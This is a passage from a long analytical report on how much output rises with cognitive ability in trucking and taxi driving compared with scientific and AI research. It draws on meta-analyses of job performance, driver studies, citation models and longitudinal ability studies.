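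The scale used for test scores can change how much more steeply performance rises with ability in one job than in another. In an invented example, validity is 0.31 in both professional and semi-skilled work, but test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points among professionals and 13 among semi-skilled workers. If the slope is 2.5 times as steep for professionals when scores are measured in each group's own standard deviations, it is 3.3 times as steep per point of test score.

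### Whether validity still rises with complexity

The lower averages don't by themselves remove the difference in validity between simple and complex jobs. If Hunter applied a *U* of 1.5 at every level of complexity, removing that correction lowers his validities to about 0.16 for unskilled work, 0.28 for semi-skilled, 0.37 for medium-complexity, 0.41 for complex technical and 0.43 for professional and managerial work. The proportional rise from the simplest jobs to the most complex then becomes slightly larger.

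Hunter's correction may account for part of the rise, though. He used the same applicant range for every job, so the jobs whose workers were most alike in ability received the largest corrections, and these may have been mainly the complex jobs. But in Ghiselli's data, where Hunter used the same average correction for every family of jobs, validity was still more than 40% higher for managers than for basic industrial workers.

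Correcting for rating error separately for simple and complex jobs would make the rise in validity with job complexity steeper. According to Sackett and colleagues, two supervisors' ratings of the same workers correlate at about 0.60 in simple jobs but only 0.48 in complex ones, presumably because complex work is harder to judge. An analyst who uses 0.60 for every job therefore underestimates validity in complex jobs by about 10%.

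In 2019 Salgado and Moscoso analysed 467 technical reports on the same test battery, covering 630 independent samples. They found slightly smaller validities than Hunter and Hunter did, but the validities still varied with job complexity. This supports Hunter's analysis but isn't independent evidence, because much of the data comes from the same testing programme.

Daniel and Todd report that the psychologists Ken Richardson and Sarah Norgate question Hunter's findings on job complexity, as well as the corrections behind the high validities. Phillip Ackerman and Anna Cianciolo tested 81 adults and suggested that the content of a task may matter more than its complexity, according to EHS Today's *Testing for Specific Abilities Might be Better Predictor of Job Performance*. A test of spatial skill might then predict performance in a spatial job better than a general test would, however simple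 the job. The study was small, but its suggestion fits Hunter's finding that psychomotor ability predicts performance best in simple work.

The twentieth-century data therefore support the rise with complexity fairly well. The rise is less certain today, because a single average of 0.22 for this century is consistent with either a steep rise or none.

The claim holds even if validity is the same in every job. The slope in high-complexity work would still be 48/19, or about 2.5, times the slope in low-complexity work, purely because output varies more. The table below gives the slopes under four assumptions about validity, using the spreads from Hunter and colleagues throughout.

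| Validity | Semi-skilled jobs | Medium-complexity jobs | Professional and managerial jobs | Ratio of professional to semi-skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter's corrected figures | 8% | 16% | 28% | 3.7 |
| Hunter's figures without the range correction | 5% | 12% | 21% | 3.9 |
| 0.31 in every job | 6% | 10% | 15% | 2.5 |
| 0.22 in every job | 4% | 7% | 11% | 2.5 |

The disputed corrections thus change the slopes a lot but the ratio between them much less. The slopes would be equal only if validity in professional jobs were 40% of validity in semi-skilled jobs, for example about 0.12 compared with 0.31. None of the meta-analyses suggests such a drop.

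Some of the criticism of the validities also applies to the spreads, because Hunter and colleagues also increased the spreads to allow for range restriction. Undoing a correction with a *U* of 1.5 would reduce the 48% spread to about 43% and the 19% spread to about 18%. If validity were equal, the ratio of slopes would then be about 2.4.

### Ratings, researchers and drivers

A more serious weakness is that most of the validities are correlations with supervisors' ratings, while the spreads come from counts of output. Multiplying the two assumes that a worker one standard deviation above average in the ratings is also one standard deviation above average in output.

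Correcting for rating error removes only the random disagreement between supervisors. If they all favour articulate workers, they will agree with one another and still be wrong about who produces most, and the ratings will exaggerate the value of ability. Ratings can also understate its value. Hunter and Hunter describe a review of military studies in which ability predicted performance more than twice as well when researchers measured performance with a test instead of ratings.

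Ratings probably capture large differences between researchers especially poorly. On a five-point scale, a supervisor can give the top mark both to a researcher with twice the average output and to one with twenty times the average. The correlation between ability and ratings then depends mostly on differences among ordinary researchers, so it is weak evidence about whether the very best are also the most intelligent.

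Few, if any, of the people in these studies were researchers. Sackett and colleagues point out that more of the evidence comes from simpler jobs, because large samples are easier to find for them. The most complex category in the Employment Service data combines professionals with managers, whose work may have little in common with research. Applying that category's slope to AI researchers means assuming that they resemble other professionals in how much their output varies and how much ability contributes to it.

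A straight line may describe the relation between ability and output poorly in the jobs that are most like research. Thousands of people can use one researcher's training method, whereas a physician can treat only so many patients in a day. Daniel and Todd guess that in complex work that can scale in this way, a few people often account for a disproportionate share of output, and that their success is partly predictable. They call this guess debatable, and say that reviewing the evidence made them a little less confident that such extreme differences are widespread. They also report that output was not normally distributed even in the high-complexity jobs that Hunter and colleagues studied.

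It is also unclear where drivers belong on the complexity scale. Hunter ranked vehicle operators second from the bottom among Ghiselli's job families, just above sales clerks. Cognitive ability had a validity of 0.28 for them, and psychomotor ability 0.44. With an output spread of 19%, the slope for cognitive ability would be about 5%, roughly a fifth of the slope in professional and managerial work. But driving a heavy truck takes training and a licence, so it could also count as skilled work of medium complexity. Drivers would then have a slope of 16% on Hunter's figures, and the professional slope would be only 1.7 times as steep, or 1.5 times if validity were equal in all jobs.

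Hunter's complexity scale may understate the demands of driving. It depends largely on a job's work with data rather than with people or things, and a driver's difficulties mostly involve things, such as a trailer on an icy road.

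## Studies of drivers

A driver's output is easier to count than a researcher's. It can be measured in miles of freight hauled for long-haul truckers and in paid rides for taxi drivers, and the costs are mainly fuel, crashes and replacing drivers who leave. *Shared Hardships Strengthen Bonds* (2024), a study of employee retention, describes trucking as highly routinised, with skills that transfer easily between firms, so it is close to the routine skilled work that this report compares with AI research. However, the studies with the best measures of drivers' output don't report how it varies with ability, and those with ability scores mostly measure other outcomes.

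### How much drivers differ

Hoffman and Burks (2020), in *Worker overconfidence*, followed newly trained truckers at a large American company for up to two years. The 699 drivers in their main analysis covered fewer than 1,019 miles in the worst tenth of weeks and more than 3,005 in the best tenth. Most of this threefold gap is luck. Weather, traffic, loading delays and the assignment of loads cause a driver's weekly total to vary with a standard deviation of 708 miles. The lasting differences between drivers are much smaller, with a standard deviation of 292 miles, or about 15% of the mean of 1,993. The standard deviation of single-week totals, which includes both luck and lasting differences, is 38% of the mean.

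These figures come from a statistical model that also explains when drivers quit. Another version of the model implies a spread of 21%, but it fits the data much worse. Neither version implies a long upper tail. If lasting differences follow a normal distribution, as the model assumes, the best driver in a thousand covers only about 45% more miles than the average one. With experience, new drivers increase their weekly miles by about 11%, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and nearly all of that gain comes in their first year.

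Taxi drivers differ by a similar amount. Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, analysed the records of 520 drivers in Yokohama, Japan, who spent 58% of their working time looking for the next customer. After allowing for district, date and hour, the slowest third of drivers took about two-thirds longer to find a customer than the fastest third. If carrying the customer takes everyone about the same time, as it presumably does, the fastest third complete about a third more rides per hour than the slowest, which corresponds to an output spread of roughly 14%. Both figures are a little below the 19% that Hunter and colleagues found in low-complexity jobs.

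The spread is larger if output is measured as what the driver contributes after costs other than wages. Hoffman and Burks assume that each mile earns the trucking company $0.70 after fuel and wear, and that each driver costs it $650 a week in overheads such as office support. The average driver then contributes $745 a week, and a driver one standard deviation better contributes $204 more, or 27%. Measuring AI researchers the same way would mean subtracting the cost of their compute, which would widen their spread too. Hoffman and Burks also use the same fuel cost per mile for every driver, so their figures don't include anything a careful driver saves on fuel.

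### What ability tests predict

In *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009) tested 1,066 trainees at a trucking company and recorded how long they stayed. Most of the drivers in Hoffman and Burks's study came from this group. The trainees took a non-verbal IQ test based on completing patterns, a test of practical arithmetic, and a planning game called Hit 15. Most owed the company the cost of their training if they left within a year, but more than half left anyway.

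Trainees in the top quarter for IQ were about twice as likely to stay six months as those in the bottom quarter. The correlation between IQ and staying that long was 0.18, and a combined score from all three tests predicted it no better. The relationship remained after controls for schooling, age, race, sex, household income and eleven personality traits.

Planning seems to account for part of the effect of IQ. In Hit 15, a player and a computer take turns adding one, two or three to a running total, and whoever reaches 15 wins. A player who leaves the total at 11 can win whatever the computer does, so the best strategy is to work backwards from 15 to 11, then 7, then 3. When Burks and colleagues used IQ alone, moving from the bottom of the IQ scale to the top cut the rate of leaving by 66%. When they added the Hit 15 score, the reduction for IQ fell to 44%, and planning had an effect of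 about the same size.

The Hit 15 score predicted dismissals as well as resignations. Its link with dismissals, which made up about a quarter of departures, is the best evidence in this study that ability affects job performance. A trucker has to plan around delivery times, traffic and legal limits on driving hours, and poor planners may arrive late more often. Resignations are harder to interpret, because more able trainees may have been better at predicting whether they would like the job.

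Keeping a driver longer saves a modest amount of money per week. Burks and colleagues put the company's investment in each recruit at $5,000 to $10,000. Spreading that over 60 weeks instead of 50 saves $17 to $33 a week, or 2–4% of the average driver's contribution. The saving is on recruitment, and the driver who stays is no more productive in any given week.

Hoffman and Burks had the truckers' IQ scores and their miles, but they don't give the correlation between the two in their article. In an appendix to an earlier version, they say that adding IQ or personality scores barely changes how well drivers' own forecasts predict their miles. This could be because IQ has no effect on miles, or because IQ affects miles but is mostly unrelated to the forecasts.

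Hunter's data on vehicle operators are still the closest evidence on job performance, and they show that psychomotor ability predicted it better than cognitive ability did. Studies of experienced drivers may also understate the effect of ability. Less able trainees leave sooner, so the remaining drivers differ less in ability than the recruits did, even if the company never used a test to select them.

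### Local knowledge and attention

Kanazawa and colleagues mainly studied an AI system that suggests routes where a taxi driver is likely to find customers. A technology company gave it to the Yokohama drivers free for most of December 2019. The researchers compared each driver's searches with the system on and off, allowing for district, date and hour. The system shortened searches by 5% on average. Searches became 7.4% shorter for the slowest third of drivers, with no detectable improvement for the fastest third, although the latter estimate is imprecise. The gap between the two groups narrowed by 14%.

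Kanazawa and colleagues measured skill by how quickly drivers had found customers in the past. They had no test scores, so the result doesn't show that the system helped less intelligent drivers most. The system probably replaced local knowledge, since drivers switched it on sooner in districts where they seldom worked. A less intelligent driver with long experience in Yokohama would have more of that knowledge than an intelligent newcomer.

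The cause of the other 86% of the gap is less clear. Some of it may be technique, such as stopping at the front of the queue at a red light, where people can see the taxi, or not driving behind another empty taxi. Some may be due to local knowledge that the system lacked, or to drivers ignoring its advice, since they followed only about 60% of its suggested routes. Drivers also chose when to use the system, and used it in only 5% of searches, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide.

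Evidence on attention is even more indirect. In *Risk of accidents and unintentional injuries in men and women*, a study of health insurance records, 36.9% of adults with diagnosed attention deficit hyperactivity disorder had a recorded accident or injury over the study period, compared with 25.7% of people of the same age and sex without the diagnosis. These figures cover accidents of every kind, and the disorder involves impulsiveness as well as inattention. The difference makes a link between attention and crashes plausible but does not show how large that link is among professional drivers.

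### Counting crashes

Cognitive ability predicts injuries on the road. Whitley, Batty and colleagues (2009), in *Intelligence in early adulthood and subsequent risk of unintentional injury*, followed 1,109,475 Swedish men for an average of 24 years after an IQ test in early adulthood. Each standard deviation lower in IQ was associated with a 25% higher rate of hospital admission for road accidents, after adjustment for confounding factors. The risk fell step by step as scores rose across the whole range, including at the top.

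Few of these men can have been professional drivers, and the admissions presumably include passengers, cyclists and pedestrians. Lower IQ was also associated with 53% more admissions for poisoning, 36% more for fire and 17% more for falls. A pattern that broad suggests that much of the association comes from how people live rather than how well they drive. Trucking companies can also turn away or dismiss drivers with bad records, so ability would matter less among those still at work.

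If the Swedish figure carried over to professional drivers, one standard deviation more ability would cut the risk of a crash by 20%. For the hypothetical driver in the theoretical discussion above, that would raise net output by 0.8% counting only ordinary crashes and by 6.3% counting rare catastrophes as well. Counting crashes therefore probably changes little for most freight, but for a driver with a tanker of fuel or a coach full of passengers, avoiding crashes could be the main way ability raises net output.

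### Limits set by the job

Truckers could differ substantially in skill despite the small spread in miles. American law limited the drivers in Hoffman and Burks's study to about 60 hours of work a week, and managers said that many worked up to the limit. The company assigned loads mainly by location and remaining legal hours, and as far as Hoffman and Burks could tell, it did not give better loads to better drivers. A better driver could therefore gain only by driving more miles in the same hours.

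There seems to have been room to do so. The average of 1,993 miles would take 33 hours at a steady 60 miles per hour. Some weeks include days off, but much of the remaining 27 hours must go on slow traffic, loading and waiting. Even a driver two standard deviations above average would need only 43 hours at that speed. So the legal limit matters, but not all of the best drivers are working right up to it. *The Churn One Pager* (2025), from the American truckers' association OOIDA, notes that long-haul drivers typically earn nothing for time spent loading and waiting. This gives them a strong reason to keep that time short, but much of it depends on the warehouse.

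The taxi data show more directly how the structure of a job hides differences in skill. The spread between drivers is about 23% for search time, which they partly control, but only 14% for rides per hour, because the rest of the job takes everyone about the same time.

Technology may have reduced the role of ability since these truckers started work in 2005 and 2006. Managers attributed the differences in miles partly to how well drivers planned routes, avoided traffic and kept from getting lost. The drivers had only basic on-board computers, whereas satellite navigation now does much of this for everyone.

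These points don't change the finding that drivers' output rises only slightly with cognitive ability, because that finding is about the job as it exists. They do mean that comparing drivers with AI researchers is partly a comparison of their working conditions.

### The slope for drivers

None of these studies measures how much drivers' output rises with ability, so any estimate has to combine figures from different groups of people. With an output spread of 15% and Hunter's validity of 0.28, one standard deviation more ability goes with about 4% more miles. Without Hunter's correction for range restriction, the validity falls to about 0.19 and the increase in miles to 3%. With the 0.31 that Sackett and colleagues estimate across all jobs, the increase is 5%. Adding the rough allowance for crashes gives a total of 4% to 11%, but the upper end applies only where crashes can be catastrophic.

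That range is uncertain. The validities are for supervisors' ratings rather than miles driven, and supervisors presumably give drivers lower ratings for crashes, so adding crashes separately may count them twice. The Swedish men also probably varied more in ability than truckers do, so a standard deviation is not the same amount of ability in both parts of the sum.

On Hunter's figures, the slope for professional and managerial work is 28%, well above any plausible slope for drivers. The contrast is weaker if validity is 0.31 in every job, which gives professional work a slope of 15%. That is nearly three times the 5–6% for a driver with ordinary crash costs, but only about 1.4 times the 11% for one who risks a catastrophe. However, professionals also make expensive mistakes, which counts of their output may omit, just as counts of miles omit crashes.

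## How research output is distributed among researchers

Based on Hoffman and Burks's figures, the best trucker in a thousand covers about 45% more miles than the average one. The best physicist in a thousand collects about 14 times as many citations over a career as the median physicist, according to Daniel and Todd. If cognitive ability caused most of the gap between physicists, output would rise far more steeply with ability in research than in driving. But papers and citations also depend on luck, colleagues, funding and fame, and most datasets on them don't include ability scores.

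### Lotka's law

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted papers by chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*n*². For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to 1.64, authors with a single paper make up 1/1.64, or 61%, of the total.

The law needs an upper limit on the number of papers per author, because without one the average would be infinite. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, the average is 3.2. The 6% of authors with ten or more papers then write 45% of all papers, and the top 1% of authors write 19%.

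Under Lotka's law, the spread of output depends heavily on the maximum number of papers assumed per author. The standard deviation is about 225% of the mean with a limit of 100 papers and 530% with a limit of 1,000, although raising the limit adds only half a percent more authors. An analyst who multiplied this standard deviation by the correlation between ability and output could therefore get very different estimates of how much output rises with ability, depending on the limit. The logarithm of output is much less sensitive to a few extreme authors.

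Many of the authors Lotka counted presumably wrote one paper and left research. His law therefore partly reflects who stays in the profession, whereas an AI company wants to know how much its full-time researchers differ in output.

### The dispute over skewed performance

Psychologists have usually assumed that job performance follows a normal distribution. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) tested this assumption in *The Best and the Rest*, using 198 samples of researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes that included 633,263 people. A power law (a distribution with a very long upper tail, like Lotka's) fitted better than a normal curve in most samples, including all 54 samples of researchers.

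O'Boyle and Aguinis counted researchers' papers in the five leading journals of each field over nine and a half years. In agriculture, 460 authors had ten or more papers, while a normal curve predicts about 35. The 3,597 authors in computer science averaged 1.45 papers, with a spread of 77%, and the 5,021 in robotics averaged 1.92, with a spread of 113%. These two samples are the closest to AI research, but they leave out conference papers, where much of computer scientists' best work appears.

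Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that much of the skew comes from the choice of measure. In their view, a good measure should reflect what workers do, combine many actions, cover a fixed period, compare people in similar jobs, and include weak performers as well as strong ones. In their data from workplaces, laboratories, athletics and computer simulations, measures that broke such rules produced skewed distributions, while those that came closer to following them fitted a normal curve better.

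The journal counts break several of these rules. They leave out everyone with no papers in the top five journals, exclude papers in other journals, and mix professors with students who helped on a single project.

Counting only papers that pass a high bar can also turn small differences between researchers into large ones. *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* shows this for academic hiring, where a high threshold can produce several-fold differences in who gets a job from small differences in average productivity. The same could happen with journals. Suppose paper quality is normally distributed, and a journal accepts only papers at least three standard deviations above the average researcher's mean. Someone whose papers are half a standard deviation better on average will get 4.6 times as many accepted as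 the average researcher.

Whether that 4.6-fold difference is an artefact depends on how performance is defined. Beck and colleagues define it as behaviour, while Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues count results. In *Cumulative Advantage* (2016), Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues point out that Beck and colleagues accept that the counts are very far from normally distributed. Results are what forecasters of AI progress need to predict. If a few exceptional discoveries drive most progress, the high bar is part of the job and the difference is real. But results also depend more on luck and circumstances than behaviour does.

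Aguinis and colleagues analyzed 229 datasets and found that output was more likely to follow a power law in jobs with more autonomy and complexity, and in jobs where each success makes the next one easier. It was less likely to do so in jobs that put a low ceiling on output. This fits the contrast with trucking, where regulations limit working hours.

### The share of the top 1%

Among scientists with long careers, output is much less concentrated than Lotka's law suggests. Daniel and Todd calculate that the top 1% of physicists with long careers write 4.0% of the papers and receive 7.2% of the citations. They put the output share of the top 1% of workers in medium-complexity jobs, such as cooks, at 3.7%, which they call not very different from the physicists' share of papers.

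However, their figures for ordinary jobs appear to be twice what they should be. They assume a normal distribution and use the spreads from Hunter and colleagues. With a spread of 19%, the top 1% of workers average 1.5 times the mean and so produce 1.5% of output, but the review gives 3.0%. That would require the top 1% to average three times the mean, yet Daniel and Todd put the best worker in ten thousand in such a job at only 1.7 times the median. The table below uses recalculated figures for ordinary jobs. The rows for physicists and for *Nature* come from distributions that Daniel and Todd took from earlier studies.

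| Measure of output | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Output in low-complexity jobs, recalculated | 13% | 1.5% |
| Output in medium-complexity jobs, recalculated | 16% | 1.8% |
| Papers by physicists with long careers | 24% | 4.0% |
| Citations to physicists with long careers | 34% | 7.2% |
| Papers in *Nature*, with credit split between co-authors | 38% | 14% |
| Citations to papers in *Nature*, with credit split between co-authors | 51% | 26% |
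| Papers under Lotka's law, with a limit of 100 per author | 55% | 19% |

After the correction, the top 1% of physicists account for more than twice the share of output that the top 1% of cooks do. Physicists differ less from other professionals. The physicists' spread is about 63% for papers and 106% for citations, compared with the 48% that Hunter and colleagues found in high-complexity jobs.

These figures describe past output, and part of any researcher's record is due to luck that will not recur. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) compares the role of luck to a lottery, in which a few people win nearly everything even though every ticket had the same chance.

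### Luck and a stable personal factor

In a 2016 paper in *Science*, the network scientist Roberta Sinatra and colleagues tried to separate luck from lasting differences between scientists. Their main data were the careers of 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and never a gap of more than five years. They measured each paper by its citations after ten years. In their model, which Daniel and Todd describe in detail, the citations to a paper are

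*c* = *Q* × *p*

Each scientist has a personal factor, *Q*, which stays the same for life. The luck factor, *p*, takes a new random value for every paper, drawn from the same distribution for all scientists.

*Author Impact* (2020), a review of ways to measure scientists' influence, gives the formula for estimating *Q*:

*Q* = exp(average of log *c* over the scientist's papers − average of log *p*)

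Suppose a physicist's three papers have 5, 20 and 80 citations. Their geometric mean is 20, and the typical luck factor in these data is about 2.5, so the estimate of *Q* is 20/2.5, or 8. The median physicist has a *Q* of about 2.5, so this physicist's papers seem to attract about three times as many citations as the median physicist's.

Three papers are too few to make that estimate reliable, because luck varies much more than *Q*. The luckiest paper in a hundred gets 9.4 times as many citations as one with median luck, whereas the scientist ranked first in a hundred on *Q* gets only 2.9 times as many per paper as the median scientist. These figures imply that *Q* explains about 18% of the variation in the logarithm of a single paper's citations. Over 20 papers, much of the luck cancels out, and *Q* explains about 82% of the variation in the average of that logarithm across the papers.

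Sinatra and colleagues rejected a simpler model in which all scientists had the same *Q*. They also found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be any of their papers, from first to last. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports the same pattern in other creative work. Lasting differences between scientists therefore seem to be real, even though nobody can predict which of a scientist's papers will be cited most.

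Daniel and Todd attribute most of the variation in total citations to *Q*, but their own figures suggest that the number of papers matters at least as much. Total citations are roughly the number of papers multiplied by the average citations per paper. A physicist who ranks first in a hundred by number of papers writes 3.8 times as many as the median physicist, a larger advantage than the factor of 2.9 that comes from the same rank on *Q*.

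*Q* includes anything that raises the citations to all of a scientist's papers, so it need not be cognitive ability. It could reflect a popular subfield, a famous laboratory or well-known co-authors, as well as good judgement or clear writing.

*Q* also appears to be less stable than the model assumes. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) finds that a fixed *Q* describes differences between scientists well but does not capture how a scientist's impact changes during a career. A scientist's two most-cited papers tend to appear closer together than they would if every paper were an independent draw. General cognitive ability presumably does not rise for a few years and then fall back, so these streaks must have another cause, such as a promising new topic. The number of papers a scientist publishes also varies over time. *The misleading narrative of the canonical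 faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) finds that only about a fifth of computer science faculty follow the conventional path, in which output peaks early and then slowly declines.

A more radical objection is that chance could produce what looks like a personal factor. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) cites evidence from repeated misprints that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. It argues that an upgraded model of random copying could also explain Sinatra and colleagues' findings. A good fit to citation data therefore cannot establish what *Q* is.

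One standard deviation of *Q* on the log scale multiplies citations per paper by about 1.6, which would be a moderate gain even if *Q* consisted entirely of cognitive ability. If ability instead correlated with the logarithm of *Q* at 0.3, one standard deviation more ability would bring about 15% more citations per paper, in addition to any effect on the number of papers.

### Where computer scientists work

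If researchers' output came mostly from lasting personal qualities, moving to a different university would change it little. Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019) examined this in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, using the careers of 2,453 faculty members at all 205 doctorate-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada. They compared pairs of similar researchers who had trained or worked at universities of different prestige.

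In the first comparison, the researchers in each pair worked at similarly prestigious universities, but one had a more prestigious doctorate. That person published no more papers in the first five years of the job but received about 300 more citations. In the second comparison, the researchers in each pair had similar training and similar publication records before they were hired. The one with the more prestigious job then published 5.1 more papers on average over five years, but published more in only 57% of pairs. By comparison, faculty in the top fifth of departments published 17 more papers over the same period than those in the bottom fifth.

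Way and colleagues conclude that prestigious departments themselves help people to publish. They found only weak signs that these departments had picked people who were going to publish more anyway. For every ten places higher in the ranking, new faculty had published just 0.28 more papers in the five years before starting. Prestigious departments also did not lose faculty at a higher rate, as they would if they were dismissing the less productive ones.

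Way and colleagues' findings are better evidence about training than about ability. Someone from a little-known university who gets a job at a famous one is probably exceptional in some other way, so comparing them with their colleagues understates whatever advantage a selective doctoral programme reflects. Hiring committees also read candidates' work and letters of recommendation, and may see promise that a count of papers misses. Way and colleagues reply that such promise should usually show up in earlier publications, but a count of papers would miss one unusually good idea.

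Departments help researchers partly by supplying extra labour. *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (Zhang, Wapman and colleagues, 2022) covers 78,802 faculty members in 25 disciplines and separates the papers they wrote with their own students and postdoctoral researchers from the rest. Professors averaged 1.92 papers a year in disciplines where they usually publish with their research groups, compared with 1.05 in other disciplines. Without the papers written with group members, the averages were almost the same, at 0.74 and 0.78.

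Professors at elite universities have larger groups, but their members publish little more per person than members of groups elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues also matched professors who changed universities in mid-career. Those who moved to departments with more funded researchers ended up with 0.9 more group members than those who moved to departments with fewer. Elite universities' advantage in funded researchers is smaller in computer science than in many fields. The most prestigious tenth of institutions has 13% of funded researchers in computer science, compared with 32% in biology.

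Labour only partly explains why professors at more prestigious institutions publish more. For each one-tenth step up in prestige, professors write 0.06 more papers a year with their groups and 0.04 more without them, so about 40% of the rise comes from papers with no group members as authors. Zhang and colleagues also counted papers without judging their quality, so their data would not show the contribution of a professor whose judgement improves a group's papers without increasing their number.

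*Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) compares foreign-trained and American-trained faculty in the United States by both the number of papers they write and the impact of those papers. Foreign-trained faculty write 0.09 more papers a year that rank in the top 1% by citations, but this difference vanishes among people at the same institution, in the same field and at the same rank. They also write 1.13 more papers a year overall, and 0.89 of that difference remains in the same comparison. Success in citations therefore seems to depend heavily on position, and the number of papers more on the person. But if able researchers reach better institutions and higher ranks, comparing people in the same position removes part of the effect of ability.

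Other studies give personal qualities a larger role. *The European research elite* (2025), which covers 11 countries, finds that institutional conditions are weak predictors of which academics are highly productive. It suggests that these academics have a stronger inner drive to do research, which is distinct from cognitive ability. In *Do Elite Universities Overpay Their Faculty?*, Garro-Marín, Kahn and Lang argue that elite American universities pay more because they hire the most valued faculty. The evidence from computer science shows fairly clearly that the workplace affects output, but not how much of the remaining difference between researchers is due to ability.

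### Noise in papers and citations

Experiments at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, have measured how much chance affects which papers get published. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with the 35% expected if they had chosen at random, and rerunning the review would again have changed about half of the list of accepted papers.

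The two committees agreed least on the papers they rated highest. One chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Counting such honours is therefore a less reliable way to find the best researchers than counting ordinary acceptances, because the honours depend even more on luck.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence followed up the papers from 2014. For the 414 accepted papers they could trace, review scores had almost no correlation with citations seven years later (0.05). Range restriction probably explains part of this, because accepted papers all had fairly good scores. Among rejected papers, those with higher scores later got more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

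A long record averages out some of this noise. Suppose one researcher's papers each have a 35% chance of acceptance and another's have a 25% chance. After five submissions each, the better researcher has more acceptances only half the time. After forty each, this rises to about 80%. But even a long record would hide how much the very best researchers contribute, because an acceptance counts the same for a breakthrough as for a minor improvement.

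Shared authorship also complicates paper counts. O'Boyle and Aguinis gave every author full credit for each paper, so ten people who write ten papers together get the same score as ten people who each write ten papers alone. *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that differences in co-author networks could largely explain the gaps between male and female mid-career researchers in numbers of papers and high-impact publications. A researcher's count can therefore depend on their co-authors as well as on the quality of their own work.

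Papers that have already been cited are also more likely to be cited again. *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (Wang, Song and Barabási, 2013) models this as one of three influences on a paper's citations, along with its intrinsic appeal and the fading of interest over time. Aguinis and colleagues note that success can also help a researcher's later papers, because editors may view a familiar name more favorably. If an early lead of 10% compounds over ten rounds, it becomes a lead of about 160%. This process magnifies an initial advantage whether it came from ability or luck.

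### From skew to slope

A long upper tail in research output can come from Shockley's hurdles, high thresholds, cumulative advantage or pure luck, so it doesn't measure how much ability contributes. But the spread in output does limit how steeply output can rise with ability, since ability cannot explain more variation than the total.

For physicists with long careers, one standard deviation on the log scale multiplies total citations by about 2.4. If ability explained all of the variation, physicists one standard deviation higher in ability would have about 140% more citations. They would have 31% more if the correlation were 0.31, the average Sackett and colleagues estimate across jobs, and only 9% more if it were 0.1. For truckers, the same difference in ability would add at most about 15% more miles, and the estimate from the driver studies was 3–5%.

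Output varies so much more in research that even a very weak correlation between ability and output would support the claim. To match a slope of 5% for truckers, ability would need to correlate at only about 0.06 with the logarithm of a physicist's total citations, or 0.09 with the logarithm of their number of papers. These physicists also probably differ less in ability than truckers do, so their slope would be steeper still if ability were measured on a common scale.

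However, citations may exaggerate the differences in what scientists contribute. If half of the log-scale effect of ability on citations came from fame that adds nothing to science, the slope with a correlation of 0.31 would fall from 31% to 14%. Some of the remaining effect may come from resources. A more able professor who attracts more students will publish more, but many of those students would otherwise have written papers with someone else, so the field gains less than the professor's record suggests.

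## Studies that follow people from early ability tests into research

A few studies look up the later careers of people who took an ability test as children or young adults. Testing established scientists instead would not show how much ability contributes to their output, because decades of research might improve their scores. A successful career can't have caused a score that came before it, though something else, such as a passion for mathematics, could have caused both.

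Ability can raise research output by making people more likely to become researchers and by making those who do more productive. Most of the evidence concerns the first effect, but only the second matters for the slope within AI research, because everyone on an AI company's research staff is already a researcher.

### Who becomes a researcher

The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. It covers more than 6,000 people, according to Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001). The researchers found most of them at about age 12 to 14 by inviting children who had scored in the top few percent on ordinary school tests to take a harder test, usually the SAT. The SAT is a university entrance exam for students four or five years older, so it distinguishes between very able children who would all get top marks on an easier test.

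Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, followed 1,586 people who took the mathematics section of the SAT at age 13 and whose scores put them in the top 1%. More than 25 years later, the researchers looked for patents and scientific publications in the participants' names. Among participants with the same level of degree, whether a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, those with higher SAT mathematics scores were more likely to have at least one patent or publication.

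This result suggests that ability does more than help people get degrees. But someone with one paper counts the same as someone with two hundred, and many people with doctorates never take research jobs, so the rising share may mostly reflect who went into research.

Lubinski, Benbow and Kell's *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2014) covers two groups from the study about four decades on. Only 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, although the participants had together published 7,572 refereed articles and secured 681 patents. Doctorates are much more common among the very highest scorers. In a separate sample of 259 people who had scored in the top 0.01% for their age, 37% earned one, according to the Vanderbilt Kennedy Center.

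Finnish data cover nearly the whole range of ability, because most Finnish men do military service and take an IQ test at about age 20. In *The Social Origins of Inventors*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017) linked the scores of 352,668 men born between 1961 and 1984 to European patent applications up to 2013. They found 4,754 inventors, or 1.3% of the men. For their main results they used only the visuospatial part of the test, which uses shape puzzles and seems to depend less on schooling than the verbal and arithmetic parts.

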